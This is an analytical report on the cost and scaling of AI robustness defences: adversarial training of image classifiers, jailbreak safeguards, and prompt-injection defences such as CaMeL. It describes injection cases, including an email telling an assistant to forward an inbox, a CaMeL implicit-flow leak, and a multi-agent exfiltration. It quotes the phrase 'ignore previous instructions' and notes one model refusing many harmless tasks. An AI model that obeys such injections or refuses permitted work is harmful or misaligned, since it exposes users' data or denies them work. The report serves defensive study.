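Those measurements show that much of the early loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. Between 2018 and 2024, the leading entries' clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.6%, and their robust accuracy rose from 44.04% to 75.28%. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the early methods may have been far from the best possible compromise. The loss also depends on the strength of the attack. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 model most robust to a weaker attack, which limits the total change to a picture, was 0.17 points more accurate on clean pictures than an undefended network of a similar design.

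### A fitted curve for compute and robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether more computing power could close the remaining gap. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of varying quality. The project took 238 training runs and more than 10^22 floating-point operations.

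They then fitted a formula to the loss, L, a measure of error that mixes performance on clean and attacked pictures. For perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. Making the network larger shrinks the first term and adding data shrinks the second, but the 0.48 remains however much anyone spends. A separate fit converts loss into robust accuracy, which is roughly 125.75% minus 74.96% × L. A loss of 0.48 gives just under 90%, the predicted plateau.

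The formula predicted the results for two sets of pictures that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The fits also suggested that the previous record-holder was too large and had been trained on too little data. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size beat it by about one point. A larger run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training pictures, produced the 73.71% record.

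Compute is roughly 7,822 × N × D, so the fitted constants also show how much compute further gains would take. Real generators are imperfect, and with the best one in the study the final term rises from 0.48 to about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. The table assumes images of that quality and the best split of compute between network size and data. Its accuracies are for an attack that uses less compute than AutoAttack and gives results about one point higher.

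| Predicted robust accuracy | Training compute (2024 record run = 1) |
|---|---|
| 73.7% | 1 |
| 74.7% | 2.5 |
| 75.7% | 6.7 |
| 78.7% | about 370 |
| 81.2% | about 130,000 |

The next point of robustness takes two and a half times the compute of the record run. Halving the distance to the ceiling takes about 370 times as much compute as that run, and each further halving multiplies the compute by about 370 again. On the simple curve in the first section, each halving added the same amount to the total.

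If anyone could make perfectly realistic pictures, using them would raise the predicted accuracy at the record run's compute by four to five points. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take well over a hundred times as much compute. Even with perfect pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would need about 10^30 FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

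The plateau is less certain than the slope. The researchers also tried a formula with no floor and one that treats data quality differently. They regard all three as supporting similar conclusions, and all three do imply that the previous record-holder's network was too large. But for one set of pictures, the formula without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56. With that much compute, the formula without a floor implies a robust accuracy of about 88%, and the main formula implies about 80%. The third formula puts the ceiling for perfect pictures at about 87% instead of 90%. The largest run used about one ten-thousandth of 10^25 FLOPs, so the experiments cannot show which formula is right at that scale.

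### Pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a floor by testing people. Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and, on average, got about 64% right. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

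After the attack, some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. People mistook one altered picture of a horse for a different animal. The researchers classified 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

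The floor therefore seems to come partly from the rules of the test. On such small pictures, a limit of 8/255 is loose enough for an attacker to change what the picture shows. If a horse is altered to look like a dog, a network that reasonably answers "dog" is marked wrong because the label is still "horse". Removing that error requires a better definition of a successful attack rather than better engineering.

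The human figure is only a rough check, because it comes from just three colleagues and the attack was aimed at the network. An attack designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. The close match with the plateau may also be partly luck, because the plateau depends heavily on the choice of formula.

### Evidence since the scaling study

The leaderboard's current top entry is a limited test of the curve. Sajjad Amini and colleagues adjusted a network after training and reached 75.28%, 1.57 points above the previous record-holder, which used the same design. By the fitted formula, that gain would have taken about four times the compute. A new idea can therefore do better than a curve fitted to existing methods predicts, although this one left accuracy well below the predicted ceiling. The leaderboard has no newer entries, which could mean that progress has become too expensive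 or that researchers have moved on to language models.

Other studies of image models also find diminishing returns. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had already reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that larger models don't bring proportionate gains. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* examined cruder disturbances, such as random noise and masks over parts of a picture. A tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. These slopes can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's because the attacks are too different.

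Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation for the remaining gap that doesn't depend on invalid pictures. They generated pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary network, these pictures vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions and look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the range was narrower for the more robust ones, but even for the best it spanned about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs on the same measure. This is a correlation, and they don't yet have a training method that exploits it. If they are right about the cause, robustness might rise much more steeply with a method that narrowed the range directly than it does with today's adversarial training.

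The slope can be quite different outside image recognition. In a case study of language models trained to detect spam, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the compute needed to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. A model ten times larger needed only about four times the defence compute, so defence compute fell as a share of the original training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The image classifiers would reach a comparable 10% only at their predicted plateau. However, the spam result depends on the training recipe. No model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack.

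Attackers can also use more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that many modern attacks succeed more often with more compute, so an experiment that fixes the attacker's compute supports only limited conclusions. A robust accuracy of 75% describes a defence against AutoAttack at its standard settings. A curve for a real adversary would need a second axis for the adversary's compute.

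## Safeguards against misuse: how many expert hours it takes to break them

Companies that offer language models to the public try to stop people from using them to make weapons or break into computers. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, because making a weapon takes many steps and a person without expertise would need help with most of them.

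The image-classifier leaderboard uses a fixed attack and measures how often it succeeds. Testers of language models can also decide what counts as success and measure how much work an attacker needs to achieve it.

### Timing the attackers

The main results of this kind come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. The institute's experts pose as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak, adapting their attacks as they go instead of using a fixed list of test prompts. The jailbreak must reliably extract answers that break the company's policies and are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute reports how much expert time it took to find one.

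The best-known comparison involves two leading systems, released six months apart, which the institute does not name. In both tests, experts asked for help with biological misuse. They broke the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than 7 hours, which the institute rounds to 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well.

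The experts broke both systems, as they have every system they have tested, so a yes-or-no test would have shown no progress between them.

However, the 40-fold figure rests on one timing for each of two models, and the timings measure slightly different things. The first system's 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had already spent finding its weakness. A developer could therefore raise the figure sharply just by fixing every published jailbreak, because the next attacker would have to invent a new one. On the other hand, the institute's team may have become more skilled in the six months between the tests, which would make the second system look weaker than it was. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said they were working on better ones.

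The institute describes the progress as uneven, but the UK government announced the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which suggests a general trend.

### Effort rather than capability

Davies gave two other comparisons, which show how uneven it is:

| What differs | Faster to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
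| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Company (recent models) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Davies and his colleagues found that more capable models were only slightly more robust to attack. Using data from a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, they compared each model's resistance to a selection of the competitors' attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies recalled that some researchers had expected the problem to shrink by itself, because it might no longer be possible to talk models into helping once they were clever enough to understand what a user was up to.

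Even this weak relationship may overstate the effect of capability, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them. However, the competition is indirect evidence about the 40-fold rise, because it measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how long experts took to devise them.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences between systems mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into building, testing and deploying defences, and to their decisions about which products get the best ones. The second row of the table supports this. Safeguards on the same model took 30 times as long to break for biological requests as for others, a gap that general capability can't explain. Companies had built extra monitoring for biology. But the institute points out that a subject with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because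 the developer can block more of it without annoying legitimate users. The safety tax for a given level of protection would then be lower in biology than in, say, computer security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits the same account. OpenAI tested its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding safeguards and found that it resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI also added new classifiers around the model, and reports that the cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It acknowledges that these safeguards inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

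### Newer attacks and newer defences

In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the best 2025 results for biological safeguards and far above the 10 minutes Davies gave for other subjects. Companies may have begun to protect cyber capabilities as seriously as biological ones, but the evidence is again a single timing of one model.

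Expert hours may also be growing less useful as a unit of measurement. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool replaces some of the attacker's hours with computing time, and the hours spent building it can serve for many attacks. A test that counts only the expert's hours would then make a system look weaker each time the tools improved, even if its defences hadn't changed. The result would describe the risk fairly but would be a poor guide to what the developer had achieved.

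Defenders also automate the search for jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in it, equal to about 80 A100 chips running for a year. Developers rarely publish such figures for their effort. OpenAI did not give an estimate alongside this figure of how much longer an attacker would now need. In September 2026, OpenAI called its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside testing it had arranged.

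### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), switch off any monitoring program and cheaply train away the model's refusals. The developer can't recall downloaded copies to fix a weakness afterwards.

According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure depends heavily on which closed models are compared. The UK AI Security Institute reports that open-weight models were broken about as fast as closed models from less careful companies, and about as fast as well-defended models asked about less guarded subjects. The important difference is what more spending could achieve. A careless company with a closed model could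 copy the defences that made its competitors' models take several hours longer to break, whereas an open-weight developer's spending on monitoring gives almost no protection against someone who runs a private copy.

Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is one safeguard that remains when the weights are shared. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that users might undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data.

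Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. Building a model with any given capability becomes cheaper over time, so the institute expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay misuse rather than prevent it permanently. In July 2026 it found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For those skills, even an unbreakable safeguard on a closed model might have given society only about half a year to prepare.

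### What one defence costs

Anthropic has published how much protection one family of safeguards provides and some of its drawbacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway.

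An early prototype was very hard to break. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was almost unusable because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

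Sharma and colleagues then improved the training data and adjusted the thresholds. Their new version, which covered the same subjects, refused about 1.74% of traffic, roughly a twenty-fifth of the prototype's rate. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the recorded attacks. But the attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the new version had an easier test.

The researchers measured the added computation and refusals most fully for a version that covered only chemical weapons. On a large set of automatically generated attacks, the success rate was 86% against Claude's ordinary safety training and fell to 4.4% with the classifiers, a figure given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations that it refused by 0.38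 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

The success rate therefore fell by 81.6 points, from 86% to 4.4%, or about 3.4 points for each 1% of extra computing. That is about 4.3 halvings, and each came with an average of 5.5% more computing and 0.09 points of extra refusals. The real slope must have varied along the way. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more attacks, so a developer could use more resources to get a lower success rate.

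### How the curve moved

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's version of the old design with three successors. Paid outsiders attacked each system, and the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

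The first successor used one larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The second added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only about 10%. In the final version, a probe does the screening. The probe is a very small program that reads signals the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two then decide together.

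The last column below divides the number of attack queries per vulnerability found by the computing cost, with the old design set to 1.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Protection per unit of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 1 |
| Single larger classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 1.4 |
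| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 7.7 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 106 |

The first step looks like an ordinary trade of computing for protection, since Anthropic used 50% more computing and roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities. The next step kept that protection with less than a fifth of the computing. The final version lowered both computing use and the measured vulnerability rate again, although refusals rose somewhat. Overall, protection per unit of computing was about 106 times that of the old design, while protection relative to refusals improved only about fivefold.

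Most of the 106-fold gain comes from the cost of computing, which fell by a factor of about 29. The rest comes from a lower vulnerability rate. This part is much less certain because testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old design and one in the final version. At the old rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the final version would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test by replacing half of the questions, raising the top reward and giving testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The last two changes probably helped the testers, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

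Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The new rate is about a third lower than the rate for the old design in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues do not give an attack success rate comparable to the original fall from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. If it also let through 4.4% of those attacks, each halving of the success rate would add roughly 0.23% to compute, instead of 5.5%. Some of that difference may come from the choice of model, because the same classifier accounts for a smaller share of the compute when it guards a larger model.

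None of these systems is known to be unbreakable. Anthropic acknowledges that testers found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme for the first generation. Testers in the later programme found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside it found at least one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic published its results in January 2026.

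### From hours to harm

Even the number of hours depends on whether one counts only the successful tester's time or everyone's. The person who found the single high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final version reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The total is closer to what an attacker should expect to spend before knowing whether anything will work. It is almost 60 times the successful tester's figure, a larger gap than the one between the institute's two models.

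Neither number is a probability of harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and 990 of them would give up after an hour while the other 10 would persist for weeks. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to 7 hours stops 99% of them. Raising it tenfold again, to 70 hours, stops nobody else. But if one of the 10 publishes a jailbreak, the 990 can use it within minutes until the developer fixes it. The same 40-fold rise in hours could therefore cut misuse a hundredfold or hardly at all, depending on facts about attackers that nobody has measured.

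Breaking the safeguard may not be enough to make a model dangerous. The institute warns that the model's answers could still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its GPQA score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

Sharma and colleagues tried to connect jailbreaks with harm using a simple model that they call illustrative. It treats a dangerous project as a series of independent steps and assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker's results. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting through would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model also allows for partial answers. The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because an attacker who fails at one step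 can rephrase the question and try again.

Developers have also not published what it cost them to build these safeguards. Anthropic's percentages cover running its classifiers, but not the salaries of the people who designed them or the computing spent on versions that failed. It has disclosed that it paid attackers $95,000 in the first bounty programme, which is probably a small part of the total. There is no public figure for the institute's two models. A 40-fold rise in the attacker's time is a little more than five doublings, and only the developers could say what each doubling cost.

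## Prompt injection: a flaw called unfixable and the price of containing it

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that a model processes for an innocent user, whereas a jailbreak is usually the user's own work. A line in an email might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. (Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the direct kind, the user types the hostile instructions.) The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, files and bank accounts, because a hijacked agent can act as well as write.

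### Why databases have a cure

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older way of breaking into databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website might paste whatever a visitor types in the surname box directly into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL there can then make the database reveal or delete its contents.

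Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never executes the text in the gap, whatever it contains.

A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the email as data.

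### "Inherently confusable"

This difference is why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) claims that prompt injection is an inherent flaw. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC technical director David C compares language models to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them for the attacker. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot repair a language model in the same way, and calls such models "inherently confusable".

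He is less categorical elsewhere in the post, saying only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. His argument also concerns current models, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a future design that kept instructions and data apart. Still, many specialists share his pessimism. OpenAI admitted in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

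David C calls the flaw inherent, but his advice is almost entirely graded. He wants developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. Marking untrusted text makes an injection harder. Logging failed tool calls may expose an attacker who is still refining his method. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" achieves little, because there are endless ways to reword them. He most emphasises using ordinary software to limit what the system can do even when an injection succeeds. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

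### How CaMeL works

One of the designs Willison points to is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It separates planning a task from handling untrusted data. He illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

A privileged model receives this request but never the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address. A separate interpreter then runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools.

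Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a thief. This may fool the quarantined model, but the model can only return an answer, and the program has no line that forwards anything. The model could still return the thief's address instead of Bob's, and the reminder would then go to the thief. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL therefore records where every piece of data came from and checks a policy before each action. If the policy allows emails only to trusted addresses, the interpreter pauses for the user to approve any other address.

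The resulting guarantee is narrower than "no prompt injection". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee's core as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only actions that appear in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new branch. The policies add a second layer, which protects against bad data within a valid plan. Neither layer stops a hostile email from causing the agent to summarize it falsely.

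### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens, so the program can leak the secret by leaving the variable unchanged. In the paper's example, a variable starts as "rich", and the program resets it only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its value and its public label, so CaMeL lets the program email it to an outsider. The paper also notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound.

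Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both treated the text as data. But the coordinator then pasted a summary of the text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers closed this gap with multi-CaMeL, an extended version that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

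CaMeL also requires work from users. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone must write and maintain the policies, and that people asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything.

### Tasks lost for attacks prevented

The privileged model fixes its plan before seeing any data, so it can't add a step if the data turn out to require one. The usefulness lost to CaMeL's safety design is therefore easy to measure in unfinished tasks. The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel jobs. It has 97 user tasks, 70 tools and goals for an attacker, such as obtaining a Facebook security code.

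Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each AgentDojo environment among several agents and tested five models, with and without CaMeL on every agent. They used 949 task-attack combinations and measured task completion separately, with no attack present. The last column below shows the drop in task completion divided by the drop in attack success, both in percentage points.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Task points lost per point of attack success removed |
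|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% | no measured protection |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks that had succeeded without it, but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost far fewer tasks. Fable 5's loss may be overstated, since it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Excluding refusals, it lost 6.7 points on the remaining 45 tasks. However, both models were already so hard to hijack that CaMeL had little to prevent.

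As with image classifiers, whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If attackers tampered with 1% of an agent's tasks, CaMeL would prevent about 3.6 hijackings of GPT-4.1 in every 1,000 tasks and leave about 403 more tasks unfinished. That is worthwhile only if a hijacking is at least 113 times as bad as an unfinished task. A stolen customer database easily meets that threshold, but a bad restaurant booking probably doesn't. For Fable 5, with refusals included, the threshold is about 1,000 times.

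The last few attacks are much harder to stop without losing completed tasks. Moving GPT-4.1 from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL reduced attack success from 0.5% to zero, but also reduced task completion from 38.1% to 24.7%. That is a loss of about 27 points of task completion for each point of attack success removed, compared with 1.1 in the first stage. With only 97 tasks, the margins of error are around ten points, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference this large is probably real.

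These figures understate the loss of usefulness, because the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies. Garby and colleagues found that switching them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the standard AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the competing system completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because the researchers who made it had an interest in the result.

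The performance loss from CaMeL can also vary with the tasks. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points with CaMeL and Fable 5 lost 21.4. CaMeL is also hard to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tries to solve this by planning the whole sequence in advance, on the grounds that the steps in most software are predictable.

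### Training the model to resist

Developers can instead train the model to ignore injected instructions. This need not reduce the number of tasks it completes, but it doesn't guarantee protection, and more training material doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it on each tool's successful attacks.

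One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse. New attacks hijacked it in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times. The number of attacks collected is therefore a poor choice for the horizontal axis of a risk-reduction curve.

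Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The retrained model completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, up from 61.86%, so the training did not measurably reduce its usefulness. But attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

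Adaptive attacks have defeated published defences against prompt injection that looked strong on fixed tests, as they did with image classifiers. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5's perfect score in the table above needs the same caution. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a harder set of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 20.8% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts. Against attacks like those, CaMeL might have shown a substantial benefit for GPT-5.5 instead of none.

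### One attempt or two hundred

System cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, now include many attack success rates, which depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The 15-attempt figures below all come from one collection of 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan built with several developers and government institutes. The rows for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from other tests, reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat, so the table doesn't show a trend over time.

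| Model | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The success rate over repeated attempts also can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, rather than the observed 20%. For Opus 4.5, the same assumption gives 99% over 100 attempts, rather than the observed 63%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so an attacker who has already failed many times is probably facing one of the resistant situations.

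A developer could truthfully report very different results from the same test, depending on whether it counts successful attempts or the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, or about a third. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, and the figures fell to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. With another model, Claude Mythos 5, the probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

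Rankings can change with the test, too. Of the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Luna was the most robust against OpenAI's own indirect attacks, with an average attack success rate of 2.94% against 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the Gray Swan collection, Luna was the least robust, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts.

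The realistic number of attempts depends on the target. Anthropic considers its own tests generous to the attacker, since a real one usually can't practise on the system he wants to break, and repeated failures may give him away. That is a fair point about an attack on one company, but an attacker who puts a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that visits it. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them.

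Willison would regard even the best of these rates as inadequate. He argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a "failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. He is right where an attacker can try with little effort and one success is disastrous, but 99% might be enough for an agent whose worst mistake is mislabelling a photograph.

### The model's risk and the system's risk

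The NCSC's claim that models are inherently confusable concerns how often a model follows an injected instruction. What matters to the user is how often that leads to harm. We can write the chance of harm from one hostile message as a product:

chance of harm = chance the message reaches the model × chance the model follows it × chance the system then allows the harmful action

Training may be unable to reduce the middle term below some minimum. The product can still be made arbitrarily small, because the other terms depend on ordinary decisions about what the model reads and what it is allowed to do.

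Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 hostile emails a year and follows the instructions in 2% of them, and that nobody can lower that rate. The number of leaks then depends on what the assistant can send. If it can send anything to anyone, it leaks data 200 times a year. If an independent check on outgoing messages lets through one bad message in 1,000, there is about one leak every five years. If the assistant has no means of sending data out, it leaks nothing, although the 200 hostile emails can still distort its summaries.

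Anthropic's browser tests show this difference. Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, so attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about eight times as often. When Anthropic then switched on "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded against either model.

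Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Auto mode also relies on programs that have to recognise an attack, and an attacker who studied them might find a message that fools both the model and the safeguards. The probabilities in the formula would then no longer be independent, and multiplying them would overstate the system's safety. Removing a permission doesn't have this weakness, because an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however persuasive the injection is.

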